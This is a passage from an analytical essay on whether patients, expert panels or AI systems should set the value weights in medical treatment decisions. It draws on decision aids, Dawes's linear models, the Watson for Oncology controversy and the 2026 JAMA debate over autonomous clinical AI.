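The aid then places each drug on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for every outcome. Venlafaxine's 44% chance of remission is five sevenths of the way from 39% to 46%, so it scores 0.714 there. It scores 0.891 on weight gain, 0.682 on sexual dysfunction and 0.844 on fatigue. Its total is

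0.40 × 0.891 + 0.32 × 0.682 + 0.20 × 0.714 + 0.08 × 0.844 = 0.785

Bupropion's total is 0.771, followed by escitalopram (0.660), sertraline (0.629) and mirtazapine (0.377), so venlafaxine comes first by a small margin.

A weight means little unless one knows the range it applies to. Swing weighting addresses this problem, which the physicians' sliders left open. Emma compares 7 extra percentage points of remission with a drop of nearly 49 points in the risk of weight gain, rather than judging the importance of remission in general. If her physician added a sixth drug with a much higher remission rate, the range would widen and she would have to make the comparison again.

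Other methods require different judgments. In point allocation, the patient divides a fixed total, usually 100 points, among the outcomes. In the analytic hierarchy process, the patient compares outcomes two at a time and software calculates weights from all the comparisons. In conjoint analysis, the patient rates, ranks or chooses among hypothetical treatments, and the weights are those that best explain the answers. An adaptive version, which uses the patient's early answers to select later questions, was the most common method van Til and colleagues found, in 16 of 50 studies.

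### Whether these aids improve decisions

Most research on these aids tests whether patients can use them. Of the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed, 28 only described an aid or its development, 9 observed its users, and 13 compared groups, 9 of them in randomised trials. Most studies reported that patients found the aids acceptable, though complexity was a recurring problem. Van Til and colleagues describe the evidence on whether the aids improve decisions as "limited and mixed".

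The studies' results are hard to combine because some compared an aid with usual care, some with educational material, and some with another weighting method. An aid that beats usual care may have helped simply by explaining the options. To isolate the effect of eliciting weights, researchers need a control group that receives the same information and thinks about its values without scoring them. Five of the 13 comparative studies had a control group roughly like this. Van Til and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Witteman and colleagues, in which interactive exercises produced closer agreement between values and choices than just encouraging patients to reflect.

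That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. If researchers judge a choice by the weights the patient gave the aid, any patient who picks the top-ranked treatment will score well, even one who filled in the numbers carelessly. Regret a year later would be a harder test. The review's search also ended in April 2023, so it offers little evidence about aids that use the latest AI models to predict outcomes. Better predictions would make the scores more accurate for a given set of weights without making the weights themselves more trustworthy.

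### Preferences that form or change during the consultation

Emma's answers may not be stable enough to support this calculation. If she gives remission 40 points instead of 50, bupropion ranks above venlafaxine, and few people could say with confidence which number better reflects their preferences.

The wording of the question can matter more. Suppose the aid asks Emma how important each outcome is without showing her the ranges. She might well give remission 100 points, since getting better is the purpose of treatment, and give weight gain 50, sexual dysfunction 40 and fatigue 20. If the software applies those numbers to the same 0-to-1 scales, sertraline narrowly comes first and bupropion falls to fourth. Of the five drugs, sertraline has the highest risk of sexual dysfunction, one of the two side effects Emma most wants to avoid.

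This ambiguity is a good reason to word the question carefully, but it doesn't justify giving the weights back to the physician. A physician who moves a slider marked "remission" faces the same ambiguity and also has to guess what Emma would say. A well-designed aid could show how much depends on her answer. With her other scores unchanged, bupropion leads if Emma gives remission fewer than 45 points and venlafaxine if she gives it more, so she and her physician can spend their time on that one comparison.

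Muralidharan and colleagues describe a deeper problem for value-flexible AI. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter's birth in about six months. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, which count for less when health is poor) recommends palliative care without giving a reason. Alice says she prefers more time to more comfort, but she might change her mind if chemotherapy caused severe discomfort or would not keep her alive until the birth. A fixed weight per month of life cannot represent her preferences, because a treatment that adds five months may be worth very little to her, while one that adds six may be worth a great deal.

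They doubt that developers can anticipate every such condition, so they want a system to set out the value considerations behind a recommendation so that physician and patient can start their discussion from them. Software that accepts free text could at least record that Alice is waiting for a birth. Basu's experiment does not show whether a language model would then give the birth the right weight.

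Many patients have never had to weigh fatigue against remission, and form a preference only while someone explains the choice. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes an interpretative model, in which the physician helps patients identify their values, and a deliberative model, in which the two reason about those values together. Both give the physician influence over the weights. The patient can still set the final weights, but a preference formed with a physician's help may partly be the physician's own. Repeating the questions on another day, or with a different clinician, would give some idea of how much the physician affected the answers.

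### What patients say they want

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults from an online panel in June and July 2024. Each participant read six scenarios, including a possible lung biopsy, a psychiatric evaluation and a relative's treatment for sepsis. The recommendation came from a doctor alone in two scenarios, a doctor with a risk calculator in two, and a doctor with AI in two. The researchers randomised which source went with which scenario. Participants rated how likely they were to follow each recommendation and how much they trusted it, then chose the source they preferred for each condition.

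Participants trusted doctors working alone most and doctors using AI least. Compared with a doctor using a risk calculator, the odds of trusting the recommendation rather than distrusting it were 35% higher for a doctor working alone and 41% lower for a doctor using AI. Willingness to follow the advice varied much less. The odds of being willing to follow it were 16% lower with AI than with a calculator, and the confidence interval barely excluded no difference.

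When participants chose a source, however, they picked a doctor with a calculator most often in five of the six scenarios, with 46% to 54% choosing it. In the depression scenario, 42% preferred a doctor alone and 40% a doctor with a calculator. No more than about 21% chose AI support in any scenario. Rossi and colleagues had told participants that a calculator's predictions can easily be explained and that an AI's sometimes cannot, and they acknowledge that these definitions probably influenced the results. The preference may therefore be for explainable predictions more than for calculators as such.

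The survey did not ask who should set the weights, and a doctor made the recommendation in every scenario. The nearest evidence comes from written answers about participants' concerns. Participants said they wanted to decide jointly with the clinician in 99 answers about doctors, 67 about calculators and 43 about AI, out of nearly 1,200 for each. They explicitly demanded to take part in the final decision or keep control of care in only 17, 5 and 1 answers, respectively. One participant welcomed risk calculators but added, "in the end, I want to decide".

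Those low counts don't show that patients are happy to leave the decision to others. The researchers asked an open question about concerns, gave each answer only one code, and found that 31% to 42% of answers stated no concern. Participants may also have taken their right to refuse for granted. But the survey doesn't support the idea that most patients are eager to set weights themselves.

### Patients who will not or cannot choose

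Some patients want the doctor to decide. This is consistent with the view, because a patient who hands over the choice is using her authority, and the patient in the thirty-years example never had the chance to use hers. A patient can also hand over only part of the choice, for example by accepting standard weights for fatigue and remission but setting her own for sexual dysfunction. A physician who accepts the task should still try to use the patient's priorities.

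This view is harder to apply in acute illness. A patient with septic shock may be unconscious, and treatment can't wait for a weighting exercise. *The ability to value* (2025) proposes a four-part criterion for such cases: having values, and being able to access them, reason with them, and act on the result. The parts can fail separately. A delirious patient, for example, may have firm values but be unable to reason with them. Emma's depression might make it hard for her to imagine caring about her life again, in which case a low score for remission could be a symptom rather than a considered preference. That possibility calls for a conversation with her about the score, but a diagnosis of depression would not by itself justify overruling her.

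When a patient cannot set the weights, someone else must, and the view naturally extends to asking what the patient would have said. Relatives and earlier conversations can help show this. In an emergency with neither, the physician has to use weights that suit most people.

### What authority the physician keeps

If patients set the value weights, Muralidharan and colleagues would still have physicians check that a recommendation fits the medical evidence, both in general and for the particular patient. Physicians would also decide which drugs are medically acceptable and watch for anything the aid omits, such as the danger of an overdose in Emma's case.

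Emma's physician can also challenge her answers. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on AI decision support, borrows a distinction between getting the facts wrong and judging correct facts by different values. The paper applies it to disagreements between software and its user, but it applies equally well to a physician and a patient. If Emma puts weight gain first because she thinks bupropion carries a 50% risk of it, the physician should tell her the risk is 1.2%. If she knows the figures and still puts weight gain first, the physician can ask why and even argue with her, but on this view she still decides how much it counts.

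*Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research in several fields, describes the current assignment of weights in medicine as "strongly clinician dominated". Letting patients set the weights would take more time than many appointments allow, and a good many patients would probably be unable to complete an aid with every score left blank. Developers can make the task easier by filling in starting values for the patient to adjust, but patients who are tired, ill or unsure may leave those values as they are, so it matters a good deal who chooses them.

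## The view that experts should fix the weights in advance

A panel of experts could choose those starting values. Supporters of fixed weights would go further and have clinicians apply the panel's values to every patient until the panel revises them.

Under fixed weights, two patients with the same findings get the same recommendation, no matter which doctor is on duty or how tired that doctor is. If the panel publishes its weights, researchers can apply them to thousands of past records and count how often they would have led to a wrong prediction. Researchers can't do this with a judgment that exists only in a physician's head. Fixed weights also relieve busy clinicians of a task that, according to decades of research, people do inconsistently.

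### Clinical against statistical judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information and forms an overall judgment, while in the statistical method a formula combines it by fixed rules. A fair comparison gives both methods the same facts, which can include clinicians' written impressions, and checks which method's predictions are more accurate. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of the about 20 such comparisons that existed by 1954.

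Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the later studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the rest the two were about equally accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate. The advantage is modest, but even when accuracy is similar, a formula is preferable in that it costs less to apply and gives the same answer every time.

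### Why crude weights do so well

The simplest formula is a linear model, a weighted sum like the one that ranked Emma's antidepressants. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) calls a linear model "proper" if a statistical procedure has chosen the weights that best predict the outcome. In an improper model, the weights are set some other way, such as by guessing, by picking random numbers or by making them all equal.

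In one of his examples, the graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants, and its ratings correlated at only 0.19 with those that faculty gave the same students later (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A proper model using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college reached 0.38. When Dawes put these three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. The committee's figure is imprecise because it is based on just 23 students, but Dawes found a similar pattern in four other comparisons.

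| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
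| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Researchers build a "model of the judge" by fitting a linear model to an expert's judgments, and then use it in place of the expert. These models did better than the average judge in all five comparisons. The usual explanation is that the model applies the expert's policy without the expert's lapses. But models with random weights did about as well, as long as each weight had the right sign, so the experts' particular weights can't have contained much expertise.

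Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in the three student comparisons and worse in the psychiatric one. Sample size probably explains much of this difference. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 variables, or about 78 patients per variable, while the studies of grades had 90 students and 10 variables, or 9 students per variable. A large hospital database easily exceeds 20 cases per variable, so a panel today should usually prefer weights fitted to outcomes.

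Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. His best medical example is a study by Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

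The philosophers Bishop and Trout take this to mean that experts making high-stakes judgments would often do better if they "ignored most of the evidence" and used a simple formula. That seems too strong for medicine as a whole. In most of these studies, someone had already picked out a few relevant facts, whereas a physician with a new patient has to find them. In Dawes's own account, the expert does this work.

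### Whether the finding covers value weights

These experiments are about evidential weights. Dawes explains their success by what he calls a flat maximum, meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same predictions. But he adds that this seems to hold only if the facts in the formula are not negatively correlated with each other.

The condition matters a great deal when a panel weighs benefits against harms. Let X and Y be two scores on the same standard scale, with a correlation of r between them. One panel counts Y double and uses X + 2Y, and another counts X double and uses 2X + Y. The correlation between the two panels' totals is

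(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If X and Y are uncorrelated, the correlation between the panels' totals is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives, and the panels mostly agree. If r, the correlation between X and Y, is 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93. If r is −0.8, the totals are uncorrelated.

Across Emma's five antidepressants, for example, the chance of remission and the chance of avoiding sexual dysfunction have a correlation of about −0.8. If only those two outcomes are considered, a panel that counts remission double ranks venlafaxine first and sertraline second, while a panel that counts sexual function double ranks mirtazapine first and sertraline last. A panel needs to weight benefits and harms carefully because effective treatments often have worse side effects. Exact weights matter less for several signs of the same disease, since those tend to occur together.

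A panel also cannot test value weights the way it tests evidential weights. It could use past records to show that a likelihood ratio of 4 is too high, but not that a bleed is one and a half times as bad as a stroke.

Dawes describes how Denver dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides had recruited ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers which effects mattered, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

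Denver was lucky that such a bullet existed. Each of Emma's five drugs is better than each of the others on at least one outcome, so a panel could not choose for her without deciding which outcomes matter more. Weighting the outcomes equally would also be a decision, and the result would depend on the scale used for each outcome. If the panel fixes the weights for everyone, it treats Emma the same as a patient who cares only about remission.

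### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the best-known exception to his findings. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are rare, even though a broken leg is enough to keep him home.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a patient in China with both advanced lung cancer and active tuberculosis. IBM's cancer software recommended the standard combination of chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and kill the patient quickly. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. They relied on a specific fact that a colleague could check and that clearly mattered more than anything in the formula. A feeling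 that a patient is frailer than the numbers suggest is much weaker grounds for an exception, partly because the formula may already count the signs that caused the feeling.

Physicians who are allowed to override a formula can easily do so too often. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no recommendation for 800 of 1,000 patients, and 10 of its 200 errors are broken-leg cases. A physician who overrides it only in those 10 cases raises the total to 810. Now suppose the physician also overrides 90 other recommendations, 40% of which were wrong. That is better than chance, since only 19% of the remaining recommendations are wrong. But the physician corrects 36 errors and introduces 54 new ones, so the total drops to 792, below the formula's 800. At that rate, 50 extra overrides would cancel the benefit of spotting the broken-leg cases.

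If both kinds of error are equally bad, a physician should depart from a yes-or-no recommendation only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. This is hard to judge from memory, because people remember the exceptions that worked. Dawes suggests that clinicians record their predictions before they know the outcome. A hospital could similarly ask physicians to write down their reason for each exception and later check what happened. If tuberculosis repeatedly proved to be a good reason, the panel could add it to the formula.

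Dawes also thinks that exceptions can be unfair. A committee that admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that no one looked for. The argument applies well to intensive-care beds and donated organs, but less well to prescriptions, since giving Emma a different antidepressant takes nothing from the next patient.

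### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, the IBM software in the tuberculosis case, is an example of one group of experts setting the weights for hospitals around the world. McDougall criticised it for ranking treatments by survival, but a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, describes recommendations based on physicians' preferences. According to the article, a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system by specifying which treatments to show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). The system searched the medical literature only for studies to display beside a recommendation that this training had already determined.

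STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers work on bladder cancer. The oncologists had little evidence on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of them wondered whether any option should be green without it, but they had to choose colours anyway. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should be able to draw on it.

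Most research on the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Zhou and colleagues combined studies from China, India and South Korea, and counted a case as agreement if the product marked the doctors' choice green or orange. The overall rate was about 82%, though the paper's counts by cancer stage add to 84%. Agreement was 89% for breast cancer and 58% for stomach cancer, where Chinese and American practice differ considerably. When only green counted, the overall rate was 53%.

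Agreement varied just as widely elsewhere. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites 96% agreement for lung cancer at an Indian hospital and about 80% across nine cancers in Thailand. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai. An unpublished Danish study found about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

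Disagreement had several causes, only some of which concerned how to weigh evidence. Leif Jensen, the Danish oncologists' director, told STAT that the system overemphasized American studies. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that adding two drugs used in China would have raised agreement on lung cancer there from 66% to 93%.

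None of these rates shows which side was right. STAT's reporters found no independent study of whether the product helped patients, and all but one of the existing studies came from paying customers or were co-written by IBM staff. The highest rate was at a hospital in Mongolia, where doctors followed the system nearly 100% of the time. The hospital had no cancer specialists, so nobody there was well placed to disagree. Its patients may still have been better off than they would have been with generalists working alone.

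In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides, which DOTmed dates to June and July 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". They attributed these to how IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the software, using a few hypothetical patients and a few specialists' opinions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM had said that the recommendations were based on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) adds that no patients were harmed. These outlets all relayed STAT's account, so they do not confirm it independently.

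IBM eventually gave up the product. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division responsible for the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

Much of this was poor engineering. A competent team could have fixed the weights in advance and still trained the system on real patients, tested it against their outcomes, and made its reasoning visible. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, described Watson recommending a drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and citing a study of patients whose cancer had spread there. He could not find out why. With a published formula, he could at least have looked for the weight responsible.

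Watson is therefore a poor test of Meehl's and Dawes's findings, because it copied the preferences of a few experts, while their formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could check. Other cancer software has applied written guidelines, which anyone can read. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists one such system for breast cancer, OncoDoc2. Specialist teams' decisions matched its recommendations in 73% of cases without the software and 93% with it. This shows that visible rules can make decisions more consistent, but not that the patients did better.

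Better engineering would not have solved every problem. Even a well-tested system would have missed the tuberculosis if nobody had thought to include it. It would also have applied one hospital's assumptions about patients, drugs and costs in countries where they did not hold. Any mistake in a weight would have been repeated at every hospital that used the system, whereas a single physician's mistake affects only that physician's patients.

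### Choosing and revising the panel

Denver's division of labour is a sensible model for deciding who sits on the panel. Clinicians and statisticians can choose which findings count and fit the weights of those findings to outcomes. They have no special authority to judge how bad a side effect is, so patients who have lived with the disease and its treatments should have a large say in any standard value weights. Neither Memorial Sloan Kettering's trainers nor the three psychiatrists in Kleinerman and colleagues' experiment were a panel of this kind.

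The panel also needs to understand the patients its weights will apply to. Memorial Sloan Kettering's patients are generally affluent, and an oncologist in Taiwan told STAT that his patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. Local panels would avoid some of these mismatches, but specialists at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand who adapted Watson to local practice then saw little point in hearing their own advice repeated. Fixed weights probably help most in hospitals like the Mongolian one, which have no specialists to sit on a local panel or to notice when a distant panel is wrong. Such a hospital might do best to borrow weights from a country with similar patients and resources and to have outside specialists review a sample of its cases.

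Even Watson's own trainers struggled to revise it. Mark Kris, who led the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a single conference presentation, and that the system could not change nearly so fast. Zhou and colleagues report updates every one to two months. But if a panel revised its weights after every promising study, two similar patients seen a few weeks apart could get different treatments because of a result that later failed to hold up. One solution is to withdraw unsafe recommendations immediately but test any other changes to the weights on past patients before adopting them. Each recommendation should also show the date of the weights behind it, so that a physician who has read about last week's trial can tell whether the panel had seen it.

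## The view that the AI system should decide without the physician

Every arrangement so far keeps a physician who can apply the weights, question them or make an exception. Some people now think patients would do better without one. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his University of Pennsylvania colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and two businessmen, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. They argue that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, with or without AI, at least in "cognitive" tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. They accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical work will still need people. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

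This view combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, which may be true, is that AI estimates probabilities better than physicians do, and nearly all the evidence concerns this claim. The second is that AI should choose the treatment, which doesn't follow from the first because the choice also depends on how much each possible outcome matters. The third is that the physician shouldn't be able to stop the AI, but a physician might still need that power even if AI should choose.

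### The case made in JAMA

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors start from the premise that language models already outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment, and managing some chronic diseases. Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) both report the main results behind it.

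| Task | Test | AI alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history | 159 simulated consultations | 85% rated favourably | 50% rated favourably |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 159 simulated consultations | 90% of cases | 37% of cases |
| Putting the correct diagnosis first | 377 complex cases for AI, 302 of them for physicians | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests to reach a diagnosis | 56 difficult cases | Correct about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Baseline |
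| Adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes | Randomised trial | Median of 15 days to the best dose | Median of more than 56 days |

The diagnosis result, from OpenAI's o3 model, is hard to dismiss. The 20 internal medicine physicians saw only 302 of the 377 cases, and those may have been the harder ones. But even if o3 diagnosed all 75 of the others correctly, it must still have diagnosed half of the 302 correctly. The cases were all complex, though, so the comparison is a poor guide to how o3 or the physicians would do with an ordinary chest infection.

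The test-choosing study compared a Microsoft diagnostic system with physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, conditions few physicians would accept with a difficult patient. In the simulated consultations, the patients were played by actors, and expert physicians judged how well Google's AMIE, an AI system for medical conversations, questioned the actors. The insulin trial involved real patients, and at least half of those under standard care had not reached their best dose after eight weeks. The trial's result is the most convincing of the five and also the narrowest, since adjusting a dose towards an agreed target takes much less judgement than choosing a treatment.

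Emanuel and his co-authors accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example on cases with atypical features. They dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies tested older versions of ChatGPT. An older model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. The models in their favourable studies are also out of date, but newer models will probably beat the physicians whom those models beat. Using a newer model would not, however, make an unrealistic test more realistic.

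Their second premise is that once AI alone is better than a physician alone, adding the physician makes the results worse, as adding a person did in a meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments. They also compare medicine with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. However, the result of a chess game is known within hours, while hospital staff may never learn whether another treatment would have worked better.

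Finally, they predict that the gap will widen, because models keep improving while physicians who rely on them lose skill. Medical Economics notes that researchers have already seen this loss in endoscopists who got used to AI-assisted colonoscopy. If it happens generally, part of the gap will come from physicians getting worse, and patients have little reason to welcome that.

Two of the four authors could profit from the change they recommend. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, which made several of the models in these studies. Prasad replies in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they promote, but this criticises JAMA more than it defends the article. Money doesn't obviously explain Emanuel's position. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma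 in medicina* reports that he spent years dismissing Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and began to reconsider after reading a book by Robert Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Curai still uses physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases, though the law may require it to.

### Tests on emergency patients' records

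Two studies from 2026 used real patients' records. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes one by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, who took 76 cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the notes a nurse might write when a patient arrives. The model named the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases, while two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%.

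The model was right for about 51 patients and the better physician for about 42. A simple test of two proportions gives a p-value of roughly 0.13, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. (A paired test would suit the data better, but it needs the results for each case.) The gap of 13 patients between the model and the other physician is harder to attribute to chance. Two physicians are also too few to represent a profession, especially when their results differ by four patients.

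Narang (2026) adds that clinical practice involves visual and auditory cues, which a text-only test leaves out. A physician who walks into the room can see that a patient is grey and sweating, even if the notes don't mention it. This omission matters much more if nobody else will see the patient than if the hospital wants only a second opinion for a treating physician who already has.

The second study tested MIRA, a language-model agent that questions a simulated patient and orders tests and treatments in a virtual health record (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*). MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, against 78.1% for physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Bao and colleagues put the physicians' figure at 77.6%, based on four physicians who worked up 290 admissions and diagnosed 225 correctly.

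Newer models have made the agent slightly more accurate. Bao and colleagues ran a later version of MIRA on 546 emergency admissions to compare it with their own agent. They tested it with three language models, and its average accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 91.7%. But even with the best model, it was right only about half the time about the 21 patients with pneumonia and 40% of the time about the 7 with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly. These groups are small, and physicians may find the same patients difficult. A hospital would still want to know about such weaknesses before it let the agent work alone, and the average accuracy does not show them.

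Tests of "AI alone" on old records also depend on physicians. Clinicians examined these patients, decided which tests to order, and wrote the imaging reports that the agent reads. If the agent requests a scan that nobody ordered at the time, there is no result. Bao and colleagues score each answer against the diagnosis in the record, so an agent that noticed a mistake by the hospital would lose a point. Their benchmark includes only patients with one of 12 diseases, so it leaves out people who come to an emergency department and turn out to have nothing serious.

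### How far the replies meet the argument

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that many of the studies in the JAMA article are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some do not support its thesis. Emanuel largely concedes the point about simulations. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and he attributed this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. The lack of rules is a real obstacle and explains why the evidence is missing, but the thesis still needs that evidence.

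Emanuel also answers that the article forecasts what AI will do four years from now. Better models will very likely score higher on the same simulations, but that would not show how well the simulations predict what happens to patients, which is what Whyte doubts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, compares tests of this kind to medical licensing exams, which isolate complex reasoning but do not reflect the breadth of practice. Hospitals still supervise new graduates who have passed their exams. The cardiologist Eric Topol's comment that the argument "remains unproven" seems fair.

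Some critics demand too much of the studies. In *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (The Blaze, 2026), an internist complains that none is a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points, such as death. A placebo makes little sense when the alternative is an ordinary physician, and patients will usually know which of the two is treating them. Researchers can still assign patients at random and have people who don't know the assignment assess the results.

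The demand for hard end points is more reasonable. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji offers a similar caution based on medicine's decades of work on quality improvement, which traditionally measures quality by the structure, processes and outcomes of care. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and a better process does not always produce a better outcome. In a Kenyan trial that Hindustan Times cites, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

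Whyte also argues that most patients cannot communicate with chatbots well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge. He probably has in mind an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when researchers entered a complete written description. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms. A participant might read that a patient had the worst headache of her life and tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", a mistake they think the patient herself would not make.

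This is a good criticism of the Oxford study, but it also weakens the AMIE study, their main evidence that AI can question patients well, because its patients were actors describing symptoms they did not have. Their better example is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. The AI system questioned the patients itself, and its treatment recommendations were better than the physicians', even though the physicians could consult them. The two sides' evidence suggests that a system that asks good questions may do well where an ordinary chatbot would not. It does not establish that the patients in those visits would have recovered faster on the AI system's advice.

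Wachter agrees that AI will often do better than physicians when it has a curated set of facts, but he doubts that diagnosis and choice of treatment are most of what physicians contribute. He notes that people once expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but expensive buildings still employ doormen, who also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen does not cause deaths, whereas physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Those errors show how much room there is for improvement, but not that AI would make fewer of them in the same clinics. They also have no bearing on Wachter's point that a patient may need someone to explain a bad prognosis.

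Whyte's more general remarks are weaker. He asked Axios whether anyone would want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room, and called medicine "an art". Many people would prefer a physician, and a hospital should take that seriously. But their preference is not evidence about whether the physician or the model is more often right.

### From a better estimate to a treatment

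Even if AI estimates probabilities better than physicians do, and correctly puts the probability of disease at 50% in the earlier example, the drug still suits only the patient with the lower treatment threshold. An accurate probability doesn't show what a patient's threshold is, so the system has to either ask the patient or use a threshold its developers chose.

An AI system could ask patients what they want. Muralidharan and colleagues' case for the patient's authority does not require a physician to hold that conversation, and a system that takes better histories might also learn more from it. The AI system would then set the evidential weights and the patient would set the value weights. Emanuel and his co-authors would do well to defend this version, but they would need evidence that the system acts on patients' answers. Basu's small experiment does not provide that evidence, because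 stated preferences changed the models' ratings only modestly.

One of the five tasks in the JAMA article is prescribing treatment that agrees with guidelines. A system that scores well on this task applies an expert panel's weights more consistently than physicians do, so the result supports fixed weights as much as it supports letting AI decide. Such a system also reproduces any flaws in the guidelines, and the internist in The Blaze considers most of the evidence behind them moderate to weak at best.

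Treatment decisions also require judging the studies themselves, and tests of diagnostic ability do not measure this skill. A model could recognise pneumonia from an imaging report without being able to tell that a trial of one antibiotic was too small to trust, or that two trials disagree because they enrolled different patients. The earlier experiments in which language models misjudged evidence give some reason for concern, but they mostly used findings about a single case, and a model might handle published trials better or worse.

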